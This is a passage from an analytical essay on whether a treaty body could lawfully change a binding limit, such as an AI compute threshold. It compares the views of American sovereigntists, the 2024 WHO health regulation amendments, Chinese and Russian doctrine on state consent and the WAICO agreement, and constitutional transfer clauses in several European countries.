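Bolton also worried about presidents who use international law against their own legislature. In October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning nuclear tests. The Clinton administration said it would continue its freeze on testing, and cited a rule that a state must not defeat the purpose of a treaty it has signed but not yet ratified. Bolton accepted that the president could stop tests on his own authority, but objected that Clinton relied instead on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the Senate had never approved.

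The political scientist Jeremy Rabkin offers a more careful theory in *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty* (2005). He starts from the fact that only governments may imprison people or use armed force against them. A constitution gives that power to officials whom citizens can identify and, in a democracy, remove. If the UN decided how a country could respond to a terrorist attack and the response failed, voters would be angry, but they could not blame their own government for a decision it had not made.

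Rabkin accepts treaties in general. States have always agreed to limit their own use of force, for example by promising to stay neutral. He objects to a state giving an outside body "exclusive and final authority" to determine when such a limit applies and when circumstances have ended it. On this view, a fixed compute limit would be an ordinary promise, but a treaty body that could lower the limit over American objections would have the kind of authority he opposes. His argument is most persuasive about war. It is less persuasive about refrigerants, because if the parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten a limit, voters can still punish a president whose delegate supported it, and the country can survive a mistake.

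### Procedural safeguards

In *Taming Globalization* (2012), Julian Ku and John Yoo proposed rules to address these worries. Courts would presume that treaties are not self-executing, much as Bradley had proposed for the decisions of international institutions. The president would have the main authority to interpret international law and to end American obligations. The fifty states would lead in carrying out treaties on subjects they traditionally control, such as family law. Law & Liberty's *Debating Sovereignty*, an essay that sets out the same programme, recommends these rules as prudent but does not try to show that the Constitution requires them. This is a large concession, because politicians often say the Constitution has already settled the matter.

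Like Bradley's presumption, these rules would still leave the United States bound internationally by a limit it had voted against, until it left the treaty.

In a Federalist Society review of Ku and Yoo's *Taming Globalization*, a law professor who shares the book's concerns finds it too procedural. The reviewer asks why, if the American people are sovereign, their elected majorities can't hand lawmaking to foreign bodies, as Europeans have done. Ku and Yoo mostly explain how the country should carry out international commitments, but the reviewer wants to know which ones an independent nation can make at all. The reviewer also doubts that fifty states can be trusted to keep a national promise.

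So sovereigntists disagree about delegation. A reader convinced by Ku and Yoo could accept a treaty body that could change a limit, provided Congress kept control of the limit's domestic effect. One who sided with Rabkin would find that much harder to accept, at least on matters of security.

### Spiro's critique

The law professor Peter Spiro gave the school its name. *The New Sovereigntists* (Spiro, 2000) accused it of practising "international law a la carte" and of using sovereignty to avoid debating whether particular treaties were good policy. Spiro answered the complaint that human rights treaties are vague by arguing that the Constitution's promises of due process and equal protection were vague too, and the states ratified them anyway. He conceded that international organisations lacked accountability, but thought their member governments usually controlled them closely.

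Spiro also denied that the United States could really stay out of treaties. Foreigners could pressure American companies and states directly, he argued, much as a boycott of French wine had helped push France to give up nuclear tests. European companies had $38 billion invested in Texas, and some of their shareholders disliked the state's executions. A country outside a treaty would also have no say in how the treaty's rules developed.

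Two of the professors he had criticised answered that choosing among treaties was neither new nor shocking, since a power to consent implies a power to refuse. They added that people who praise international law as an end in itself, whatever its content, feed the hostility they complain about.

Spiro's predictions have a mixed record. The United States stopped executing people for crimes committed as minors, as he expected, but it did so because of a 2005 Supreme Court ruling, not a boycott. Texas still executes adults. Spiro (2013), in *Sovereigntism's Twilight*, acknowledged that sovereigntists were winning in the courts but maintained that they were "bound to fail" because globalisation would overwhelm them. He set no date, and so far American policy has moved in the other direction.

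### The 2024 health regulations

The International Health Regulations set out what countries must do about outbreaks that could cross borders, such as reporting them promptly to the WHO. On 1 June 2024 the WHO's member states amended them in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) lets the WHO's director-general declare a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alert. The WHO must also work to give countries fair access to vaccines and other health products in an emergency. Each country must name a national authority for the regulations, and a new committee of governments helps with compliance but cannot punish anyone.

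Amendments to the regulations take effect by tacit acceptance, so they bind any state that does not opt out in time. After the WHO notified governments of the amendments in September 2024, each had ten months to reject them. The American deadline was 19 July 2025. It still applied after Trump started to withdraw the United States from the WHO in January 2025, because the regulations can also bind countries outside the organisation. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio rejected the amendments on 18 July. Italy's health minister sent his country's rejection the same day, according to the Italian news agency 9colonne.

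The United States gave its reasons in a press release from Kennedy's Department of Health and Human Services, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), and in a joint statement by the two secretaries that the department published with it. The table compares the main claims in both documents with the amended regulations.

| US government's claim | What the regulations provide |
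|---|---|
| The WHO could order lockdowns and travel restrictions | False. It can only make recommendations, which are "non-binding advice" |
| Countries must adopt digital health documents | False. Documents may be digital or non-digital |
| The WHO gains authority over pandemic declarations | True. The director-general can declare the new alert |
| The WHO will promote "equitable access" to health products | True, but countries' duty to help is subject to their own laws and resources |
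| The amendments threaten open debate about public health | Doubtful. They ask countries to be able to address misinformation, without requiring censorship |
| The amendments would bind the United States even after it left the WHO | True, unless it rejected them in time |

The government's most alarming claim was therefore its least accurate. Kennedy made a better argument in a video released the same day. According to FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025), he conceded that many of the amendments were non-binding but complained that countries would find them hard to resist in practice. This is a political claim, so the text of the regulations cannot refute it. Ayelet Berman, a health law expert whom FactCheck.org consulted, agreed that governments that ignore WHO advice may face criticism at home and abroad.

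Another of its experts, Gian Luca Burci, pointed out that several states closed their borders or imposed mass lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic although the WHO had not recommended either measure. This shows that governments felt free to do more than the WHO advised, but it is weaker evidence about governments that want to do less, which were Kennedy's concern.

Some defenders of the amendments also overstated their case. Lawrence Gostin, who helped draft them, told FactCheck.org that nothing in the regulations undermines national sovereignty. Yet Article 43 forbids governments to restrict international traffic through additional health measures when a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available and would protect health equally well. A government that holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must generally explain why to the WHO. This binding rule discourages travel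 restrictions, which is the opposite of what HHS feared. It was already in the regulations before 2024, so rejecting the amendments did not free the United States from it.

The UK health minister Ashley Dalton (2025) told Parliament in *International Health Regulations amendments* that nobody had proposed giving the WHO power to impose domestic decisions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the early drafts, in which some governments proposed in 2022 to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of recommendations and have states undertake to follow them. Negotiators dropped both ideas. Critics had good reason to watch the talks, but by July 2025 they were attacking powers that the final text did not contain.

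HHS also complained that the process was rushed and allowed too little public input. The negotiations took more than a year, and the United States had itself proposed thirteen amendments in January 2022. This answers the complaint about haste but does much less to answer the one about public input, because the American negotiators worked for the executive branch and Congress never voted on the result. Since 2022, Senator Ron Johnson has promoted a bill that would require Senate approval for the WHO's separate pandemic treaty, and the House of Representatives passed it in 2024.

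The presidency changed hands during the ten-month period for objections. If the period had ended in December 2024, the Biden administration, which had helped negotiate the amendments, would presumably not have objected. An opt-out therefore protects the wishes of the government in office when the deadline arrives.

### From health to artificial intelligence

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN's climate convention and its scientific panel on climate change. The American withdrawal from the WHO took effect two weeks later, ending the country's vote in the assembly that amends the health regulations. HHS says new amendments can still bind the United States if it fails to object. Spiro warned of this position in 2000, comparing the country to an unregistered voter who complains about the result. The January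 list did not include the Montreal Protocol, whose parties can outvote the United States on a binding limit.

The administration has opposed international control of AI in general terms. In June 2026 it held the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, and presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI as an opportunity instead of something to restrict. Deputy Secretary Christopher Landau called global AI governance at the United Nations a "myth" and said more than twenty countries supported the American initiative.

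Trump went further at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. He also said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution.

The administration is making two objections. One, similar to Bolton's and Rabkin's, is that foreigners should not decide how Americans develop AI. The other is that a limit would slow down a valuable industry. That objection would apply equally to a limit set by Congress. Helberg used "innovation sovereignty" to mean a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, which has little to do with who makes its laws.

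Many Americans are more open to international limits. Xinhua mentions that several leaders of the American AI industry had recently called for a coordinated slowdown. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. In a 2024 survey, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. Support for an agency is only weak evidence, though, that people would accept decisions that their own government had voted against.

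### What would satisfy a sovereigntist

An American veto comes closest to meeting the objection. No foreign majority could then impose a new limit on the United States, so Rabkin's worry about final authority would mostly disappear. Bolton's complaint about the test ban would still apply, because a president could vote for a limit that the Senate opposed. Congress could deal with that by forbidding the American delegate to vote yes without its approval.

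The health regulations are the best test of an opt-out, and it worked as designed, since the United States avoided the amendments by sending a notice. Kennedy and Rubio nevertheless complained that the amendments had been about to bind the country. They objected partly to the default, under which a distracted or sympathetic administration commits the United States by doing nothing. A domestic statute could reverse that default by requiring the president to object to a change unless Congress had voted to accept it. Johnson and his allies might well support such a rule, but it would leave the United States outside the common limit whenever Congress failed to vote.

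Congress could also insist on a sunset clause that would end American participation after, say, five years unless Congress voted to renew it. Legislators would then regularly reconsider the decision, and the treaty's supporters would have to persuade them again each time. Between renewals, other members could still outvote the United States, so a sunset would suit someone who accepts Ku and Yoo's reasoning better than someone who accepts Rabkin's.

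Those who reject delegation altogether would accept only a treaty that fixes the limit and requires a new ratification for every change. Even that treaty would not satisfy an administration that opposes the limit itself, and Trump's speech suggests that his administration opposes such a limit on AI.

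## Chinese and Russian insistence on state consent

China and Russia also reject obligations they have not accepted. American sovereigntists rely on the authority of their own constitution and voters, whereas China and Russia usually rely on international law and claim the same protection for every state, which appeals to many smaller countries. Their reliance on international law also makes their position easier to test, because both have joined treaties that let other states overrule them.

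### Sovereign equality and non-interference

The fullest joint statement of the doctrine is the *Declaration on the Promotion of International Law*, which the two foreign ministers signed in Beijing on 25 June 2016. It rests on sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing. The ministers took this to mean that each state has an equal right to help make, interpret and apply international law, so a group of powerful states cannot decide what the law requires of everyone else. They added that states should settle disputes only through procedures they have consented to.

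In July 2016, an international tribunal ruled against most of China's claims in the South China Sea, in a case brought by the Philippines. China had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. The convention provides for compulsory arbitration and lets a tribunal decide whether it has jurisdiction. In 2006 China excluded some subjects from arbitration, as the convention allows, including disputes over sea boundaries. China argued that the case was really about those subjects and about who owned the islands, which the convention does not cover. The tribunal disagreed. China refused to take part in the case or accept the award.

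Both sides could claim to respect consent, but they disagreed about what China had consented to in 1996 and who could settle that question. The same disagreement could arise whenever a treaty body changes a limit under a clause its members accepted in advance, and a state that insists on deciding for itself how far its earlier consent extends in effect keeps a veto over the change.

Non-interference means that outsiders should stay out of a state's internal affairs. The UN Charter forbids the UN to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council enforces peace. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that one state's intervention in another is unlawful only if it is coercive. China and Russia use the idea more broadly. Their 2016 declaration condemned unilateral sanctions and some laws that apply to conduct abroad, and Chinese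 officials often describe foreign criticism of China's human rights record as interference.

Non-interference is a weak objection to a decision by a treaty body that a state has joined. International lawyers have accepted since a 1923 opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice that a matter stops being purely domestic once a state takes on treaty obligations about it. A government that had ratified a compute limit could not then call its training runs an internal affair. Non-interference is a better reason for refusing to join, or for defining the body's powers narrowly at the start.

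Xi Jinping gave the doctrine a more reformist form on 1 September 2025, when he announced the Global Governance Initiative at a summit in Tianjin. Its first principle is sovereign equality, which he described as the right of all countries, whatever their size or wealth, to take part in global decisions and benefit from them. In June 2026 the Chinese government presented a white paper on the subject, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, at a press conference pictured in Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Similar language now appears in statements about AI. The leaders of nine states, including China and Russia, opened a declaration on AI cooperation with an appeal to equality and consultation, according to the text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

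A voting rule can, however, treat states equally without requiring each one's consent. If every state has one vote and a two-thirds majority binds them all, the states are equal, but those that lose the vote have not consented to the result. The argument that developing countries deserve a bigger say therefore does not justify giving each country a veto. In its statements, China tends to demand both equality and consent without saying which should prevail.

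### Russia's Article 79

Russia has also written a defence against international decisions into its constitution. In July 2015 its Constitutional Court ruled on how to treat judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that conflict with the Russian constitution. It reasoned that treaties rank above ordinary statutes but below the constitution, so Russia could, as an exception, refuse to carry out a judgment if there was no other way to avoid violating the constitution. The judges cited courts in Germany, Italy and elsewhere that had also limited the effect of Strasbourg's rulings.

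Parliament turned this reasoning into a formal procedure that December, and the Court used it twice. In April 2016 it held that Russia could not give convicted prisoners a general right to vote, because the constitution expressly denies them one. In January 2017 it blocked the payment of about €1.9 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up. The Yukos ruling was much harder to defend, because the constitution contains no comparable rule against paying compensation.

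The constitutional amendments of July 2020 extended the principle beyond human rights. Article 79 now provides that Russia will not execute an interstate body's decision if the decision rests on a treaty interpretation that conflicts with the Russian constitution. The Constitutional Court decides whether there is a conflict.

This is narrower than a general right to ignore international bodies. A treaty body that lowered a compute threshold within limits Russia had ratified would not obviously contradict the constitution. But a neighbouring article, also added in 2020, commits Russia to preventing interference in its internal affairs, and a willing court could interpret that commitment broadly.

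Germany's Constitutional Court also claims final authority over what the German constitution allows, so the Russian judges had some basis for citing it. The main difference is who brings the case. German voters sue to stop their own government from giving powers away. In both Russian cases, the Ministry of Justice, which was supposed to arrange compliance, asked Russia's Constitutional Court for permission not to comply. Article 79 therefore does less to restrain the executive than to excuse it from complying. The excuse applies only in domestic law, and Russia remains in breach toward other states. Russia's dispute with Strasbourg ended in 2022, when the Council of Europe expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine.

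### Who approves treaties in China

China's constitution gives the power to ratify treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a smaller body that legislates between the full congress's yearly sessions. The State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates treaties. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, the Standing Committee had to ratify political treaties and any treaty that conflicted with Chinese statutes, while the State Council could approve many others by itself. The law also required changes to a treaty to follow the same procedure as the original, so an amendment would normally go back to whichever institution had approved the treaty.

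That rule fits badly with adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, which take effect whether or not China has finished its own procedure. China has tolerated this mismatch. State Council regulations from 2010 let the environment ministry set yearly national quotas for ozone-depleting substances, so officials can follow a faster international schedule without a new statute.

Ratification can be quick in China, where delay comes from the leadership's view of a treaty and hardly at all from the legislature. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026) approved a new agreement on AI cooperation on 6 November 2026, sixteen weeks after the foreign minister signed it. The US Senate took almost six years to approve the Kigali Amendment. Requiring fresh ratification for every change therefore delays the Chinese government little when it wants the change, and still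 lets it refuse when it doesn't. China took more than four and a half years to accept Kigali, and it has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which it signed in 1998.

### Where they accept binding decisions

Both governments are most comfortable with binding decisions that they can block. Each is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and can veto its resolutions. China also founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and holds roughly a quarter of the votes, enough to block the bank's most important decisions, which need a three-quarters majority.

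Russia has gone further in the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The union's commission sets common tariffs and product rules that apply directly inside the member states, which is more than most treaty bodies can do. The commission's board can decide many matters by a two-thirds vote, but a member that objects can appeal to ministers, then prime ministers and finally presidents, who decide by consensus. Russia has by far the largest economy in the union. It evidently considers directly applicable law made by an international body compatible with sovereignty, at least when Russia dominates the body.

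The WTO is a better test, because neither country controls it. When China joined in 2001, it accepted a system in which the losing side can block a ruling only if every other member, including the winner, agrees to drop it. In 2014 China lost a case about its export limits on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and abolished the quotas early the next year. After the United States paralysed the WTO's appeals court by blocking judges' appointments, China joined a substitute appeals system in 2020. It had no duty to do so and could have escaped some unfavourable rulings by staying out.

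WTO judges apply rules that the members have already accepted, and they may not add new ones. The Montreal Protocol comes closer to the power in dispute. China, which joined in 1991, has one vote among the parties and cannot veto an adjustment. It was a major producer of HCFCs when the parties brought forward the phase-out in 2007, but that decision passed by consensus and came with money for developing countries, so it does not show how Beijing would have reacted to being outvoted. Still, both China and Russia ratified a treaty under which they could be outvoted.

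### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest evidence comes from the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China designed and Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the People's Republic of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

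China presents WAICO as a remedy for unequal influence. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), argues that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point at the launch, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) instead describes the project as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Such a push fits poorly with a doctrine centred on the UN Charter, although the agreement lists convergence with the UN's work among WAICO's functions.

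The international lawyer Magliveras has written an article-by-article commentary on the agreement. A Council of all the members meets in plenary session each year, and at least two-thirds of them must be present. It decides by consensus or, if every effort to reach consensus has failed, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

Magliveras calculates that any 13 of 29 members could carry a decision, but the correct figure is 14. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.3, so the quorum is 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes. The table gives the numbers for three sizes of membership: the three states whose ratification brings the agreement into force, the 29 original signatories and the 38 founding members.

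| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Abstentions lower these numbers if members who abstain do not count as voting, as in the UN General Assembly. With 20 members present and five abstaining, ten votes would be enough. Magliveras also warns that a single vote could carry a decision in an organisation of three members, but that is true only if every other member present abstains.

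So China has founded an organisation whose other members can outvote it. With all 38 members present and voting, blocking a decision takes 13 no votes, and China has only one. If few members attended a meeting, a minority of the membership could pass a decision. China's agreement to these rules is evidence against the view that it regards majority voting as incompatible with sovereignty.

This may be because the votes do not matter very much. The Council decisions that Magliveras describes concern running the organisation, such as admitting members, approving outside donations and setting each member's annual contribution. The Council can bind members in the sense that they owe those contributions. The functions he lists for AI policy are much softer. WAICO is to coordinate strategies and technical standards, share good practice and build consensus. He suggests that it could issue legally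 binding principles without a new treaty, but he cites no article giving it that power.

Russia's way of joining supports the modest reading. Its 1995 law on treaties requires parliament to ratify any agreement that makes an international organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. Parliament did not hold such a vote before Russia accepted the WAICO agreement. Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had accepted it by government decree. The Russian government therefore seems to think that the Council cannot impose rules on it. Chinese officials describe the organisation in similar terms. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote a foreign ministry spokesman saying it would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South.

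WAICO is thus good evidence that China will accept being outvoted on an organisation's internal business, but almost no evidence about whether China would let a majority lower a limit on its own AI developers. Members can also leave on a year's notice.

### Principle or interest

On one reading, China and Russia sincerely believe that states should be bound only by rules they consent to. In the nineteenth century, foreign powers used force to impose treaties that fixed China's tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. This history, which is taught in every Chinese school, gives the government reason to distrust rules that others write. Non-interference has been official Chinese policy since the 1950s, when the country was poor and isolated, and it remains so now that China is neither. Lauri Mälksoo's *Russian Approaches to International Law* (2015) traces Russia's strongly state-centred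 view of law back to well before the present government.

The other reading is that both governments invoke consent when it suits them. The clearest evidence comes from Russia, which annexed Crimea two years before it signed a declaration against the use of force. It invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 and continued after the International Court of Justice ordered it to suspend the invasion in March of that year. A state that respected consent as a principle would have to respect Ukraine's. Russia seems to use the doctrine for little more than protecting itself.

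China's record is more mixed. It accepted the WTO's judges because membership brought access to markets, but it rejected the tribunal that ruled on the South China Sea. This pattern is consistent with self-interest, but also with a sincere principle that applies with full force only to territory and security. Great powers generally behave this way. The United States withdrew from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, during a case it was about to lose.

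WAICO is slight evidence against the purely cynical view of China's insistence on consent. Most of its members are developing countries with close ties to Beijing, so China could probably have won most votes in a Council with real powers over AI, yet it founded a weak one. China may believe what it says about consent, or it may have expected fewer states to join a stronger body.

China's motive matters to treaty drafters because it determines what might change China's position. If China is acting mostly out of interest, money or access to technology could make it somewhat more flexible, as funding did in the ozone talks of 2007. If it is acting mostly on principle, only a procedure that preserves consent will work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is somewhat encouraging in either case. China and Russia both joined it, although its members can settle a disputed technical change to the annexes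 by a two-thirds vote. In 2018, both voted against letting the convention's organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks, but the majority approved it. They had accepted that others might outvote them on a list of chemicals, but they resisted when the majority gave the organisation a new kind of task.

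## Can a constitution permit the transfer in advance?

China and Russia insist on state consent, yet both belong to treaties under which other states can outvote them. Many democracies have a similar compromise in their constitutions, which let parliament transfer specified powers to an international body, usually by a larger majority than an ordinary statute needs. In these countries, the constitutional objection can mostly be met by winning enough votes, and it only rarely rules out a transfer. The US Constitution has no such clause, which is partly why American lawyers have to argue from its general rules on legislation and treaties.

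### Four constitutions and their prices

The Netherlands has the least demanding requirements. Article 92 of its constitution allows a treaty to confer legislative, executive and judicial powers on an international institution. A simple majority in each chamber is enough unless the treaty conflicts with the constitution, in which case Article 91 requires two-thirds of the votes cast. Dutch courts may not review treaties against the constitution, so parliament itself decides whether a treaty needs the two-thirds majority.

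Article 90 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Poland* (1997) lets the country delegate the powers of state authorities "in relation to certain matters". Consent requires a two-thirds vote in both the Sejm, the lower house, and the Senate, or a referendum. In 2005 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal rejected a challenge by three groups of deputies to Poland's accession to the European Union, but it read "certain matters" as barring Poland from delegating all the powers of a state authority or every matter in a given field.

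Section 20 of Denmark's constitution requires a five-sixths majority of all members of parliament. A government with only an ordinary majority can call a referendum instead. The bill then fails only if most voters reject it and the no votes equal at least 30 percent of the electorate (Krunke 2014, *The Danish Lisbon Judgment*). This test is lenient, but governments still dread it. Two parties opposed the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, so it could not get a five-sixths majority, according to Krunke's *From Maastricht to Edinburgh* (2005). Danish voters rejected the treaty that June and accepted it a year later, after Denmark had negotiated exemptions.

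Article 115 of Norway's constitution requires three-quarters of the votes, with at least two-thirds of the members present. It covers only organisations that Norway belongs to or will join.

| Country | What parliament may transfer | Votes needed in the lower or only chamber if all members vote | Other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Legislative, executive and judicial powers | 76 of 150, or 100 if the treaty conflicts with the constitution | None |
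| Poland | Powers "in relation to certain matters" | 307 of 460 | Referendum |
| Norway | State powers "within specified fields" | 127 of 169 | Constitutional amendment |
| Denmark | Powers "to a certain specified extent" | 150 of 179 | Referendum |

Parliament meets this requirement once, when the country joins. Later parliaments get no vote on each new limit, so the clauses answer the constitutional objection much better than the democratic one.

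### Binding on Norway or binding in Norway

Norway's stricter majority requirement, in Article 115, applies only to transfers of the power to take certain decisions. In *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023), the Supreme Court of Norway distinguished decisions binding *on* Norway from decisions binding *in* Norway. Decisions binding in Norway impose duties on people or companies without any further step by Norwegian authorities, and Article 115 covers transfers of the power to take them. If a body can bind only the state, a simple majority under Article 26 is generally enough.

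A Montreal-style adjustment binds the state, which must then change its own regulations. Norway could therefore accept the power to make such adjustments, one of the most contested in treaty law, by the same majority it needs for an ordinary treaty. The justices added, quoting an earlier opinion, that the government's power to commit Norway in this way is "hardly unlimited", but they did not say what the limits are.

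The distinction is formal. A parliament that must carry out a decision or put the country in breach has little real choice, even if its own regulation puts the decision into effect. Norwegian law bases its requirements mainly on legal form, whereas the German judges in the CETA case looked more at how much control parliament had lost.

### How Norway handles small transfers

Norway has twice voted against joining the EU but takes part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). EU rules increasingly leave decisions to EU agencies, and Article 115 does not cover transfers of power to them because Norway does not belong to the EU. Norwegian governments have instead relied on an unwritten exception that lets the Storting, Norway's parliament, approve a transfer by simple majority if it is "of limited significance". By 2023 the Storting had used this exception 22 times in EEA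 matters. It had used the three-quarters procedure only twice, for the EEA itself in 1992 and for EU financial supervision in 2016.

In 2021 the Storting asked the Supreme Court whether this exception covered new railway rules that would let an EU agency take some decisions about train manufacturers and companies wanting to run trains in Norway. The alternative would have been a constitutional amendment. All nineteen justices said the exception applied. An English summary of the opinion by the Supreme Court of Norway (2021) stresses how the Storting's practice had developed, especially since 1992.

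This reasoning is somewhat circular. Article 115 protects a minority of just over a quarter of the Storting, but the justices let the past practice of successive majorities create an exception to it.

The 2023 case tested the exception in a dispute over EU energy rules. The Storting approved the rules in March 2018 and rejected, by 72 votes to 24, a proposal to use Article 115. The campaign group No to the EU sued. Under the rules, national regulators settle questions about cross-border power cables among themselves. If they cannot agree within six months, or if they jointly ask for help, the EU's energy agency, ACER, drafts a decision and the EFTA Surveillance Authority adopts it for Norway. (The Authority polices the EEA agreement in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.) Norway's energy regulator must then carry out the decision, usually by an order to the state grid company. The Authority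 can also demand information from energy companies and fine them up to 1 percent of annual turnover if they refuse.

The justices counted the decisions about cables as a transfer, even though those decisions bind only the regulator and so look like ordinary international obligations. Their reason was that the EU rules forbid the government to instruct the regulator, which deprives ministers of a means of control that Norway's constitution normally gives them. A treaty that requires an independent national agency to obey a treaty body could count as a transfer for the same reason.

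All seventeen justices still found the transfer minor, based on a list of factors from the 2021 opinion. The table lists these factors alongside a hypothetical compute threshold that would apply directly to companies.

| Factor | EU energy rules | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Type of power | Decisions in individual cases | A general rule, closer to legislation |
| Breadth | Running existing cross-border cables | One number |
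| Discretion | Mostly technical | Small if the treaty ties the number to a stated level of capability, otherwise large |
| Norway's part in the decision | A voice in ACER but no vote | A vote, though others could outvote it |
| Ability to correct bad results | Limited | Very limited without an opt-out |
| Interests at stake | Vital, but with little effect on prices | Which companies may build the most powerful AI systems |

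The narrowness of the power and Norway's own vote favour treating the transfer of power over the threshold as minor, but the type of power and the interests at stake probably weigh more heavily against it. The justices accepted the energy rules partly because ACER could not make the big choices, such as whether to build a cable or restrict exports, and setting a compute threshold would be a big choice. A cautious government would seek a three-quarters majority under Article 115, which would be available because Norway would be a member of the treaty body. An equivalent power over refrigerants would be much more likely to pass as minor.

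The justices also said that if the Storting has properly considered whether a transfer is minor and concluded that it is, a court should overrule it only if the error is clear beyond reasonable doubt. They did not need this rule in the energy case, which they thought clear.

Their ruling is weakest on gradual transfers. No to the EU argued that the Storting must consider earlier transfers in the same area, since several small ones can add up to a large one. The justices acknowledged the risk of circumvention but found no such duty in the constitution's text or in the Storting's practice. They also worried about having to decide which transfers belonged together and how far back to look. They left open whether there might be exceptions. As the ruling stands, the Storting could give a treaty body its powers in five steps by simple majority, even if transferring them all at once would have required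 a three-quarters majority.

The group says the majority required to transfer powers is already falling. *Prosedyreforordningen på 1-2-3* (Harper, 2026) describes a proposal to let the Surveillance Authority demand information from companies in state-aid cases and fine them. According to Harper, the justice ministry's lawyers thought in 2014 that this needed a three-quarters majority but now accept a simple majority. Harper writes for the losing side, and the change in legal opinion doesn't prove that the new opinion is worse. But it is the kind of drift one would expect when a majority assesses whether it needs a larger majority.

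The EU's AI Act may provide another test. It gives the European Commission power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose AI models. In mid-2026 the Act was not yet part of the EEA agreement, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law.

### Denmark's demand for a definition

Denmark's Supreme Court has said the most about how precisely a country must define the powers it transfers. In April 1998 it rejected a challenge by a group of citizens to Danish membership of the EU under the Maastricht Treaty. The dispute centred on a few words in section 20 of the Danish constitution that translators have rendered differently. Harck and Olsen (1999), in *European Community—Maastricht Treaty—delegation of power to international organizations under Danish Constitution*, note that the foreign ministry's version allows delegation "to such extent as shall be provided by statute",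 which seems to permit delegation by any statute. Danish scholars preferred "to a specified extent", which requires parliament to specify how much power it delegates.

The Supreme Court of Denmark's *Case no. 199/2012* (2013) repeats the test from 1998, which requires a "positive delimitation" of both the fields in which an international body may act and the kind of power it receives. Parliament may describe the fields in broad categories and leave room for discretion, but it may not let the body define its own powers.

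A power to change a compute threshold would pass this test more easily than the EU treaties did, because the treaty could name the quantity, the purpose and the permitted range. A clause allowing the body to limit "any other dangerous activity" would be doubtful, because the body would be deciding for itself what it may regulate.

Danish law is less strict than German law about changes to voting rules. In the 2013 case, thirty citizens argued that the Lisbon Treaty needed a new section 20 vote because it replaced many national vetoes with majority voting. The judges disagreed, holding that section 20 concerns what Denmark has delegated and to whom, not how much control the Danish parliament keeps. A new vote is necessary only if an organisation changes so much that it effectively becomes a different one, or if the change breaks a condition in the Danish statute that approved the transfer.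 A treaty body could therefore normally move from consensus to majority voting without a new supermajority in Denmark. A parliament that wants to protect its veto should make the voting rule a condition in the approving statute.

Section 20 covers not only decisions with direct effect but also other powers that the constitution gives to Danish authorities, including the power to make treaties. A critic could argue that a treaty body uses that power on Denmark's behalf when it changes Denmark's obligations. This argument seems weak when the body only changes a number within an agreed range, because Denmark has already made the treaty. It becomes more plausible as the range widens.

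According to Krunke, Danish courts must refuse to apply an EU act in the exceptional case where it clearly exceeds the powers Denmark transferred, even if the EU's Court of Justice has upheld it. The Danish Supreme Court did something close to this in December 2016, when it declined to let an unwritten EU principle against age discrimination override a Danish statute on severance pay, because the Danish accession act gave no basis for it. A treaty body that exceeded its mandate would also risk courts refusing to apply its decisions.

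### What force the decision has at home

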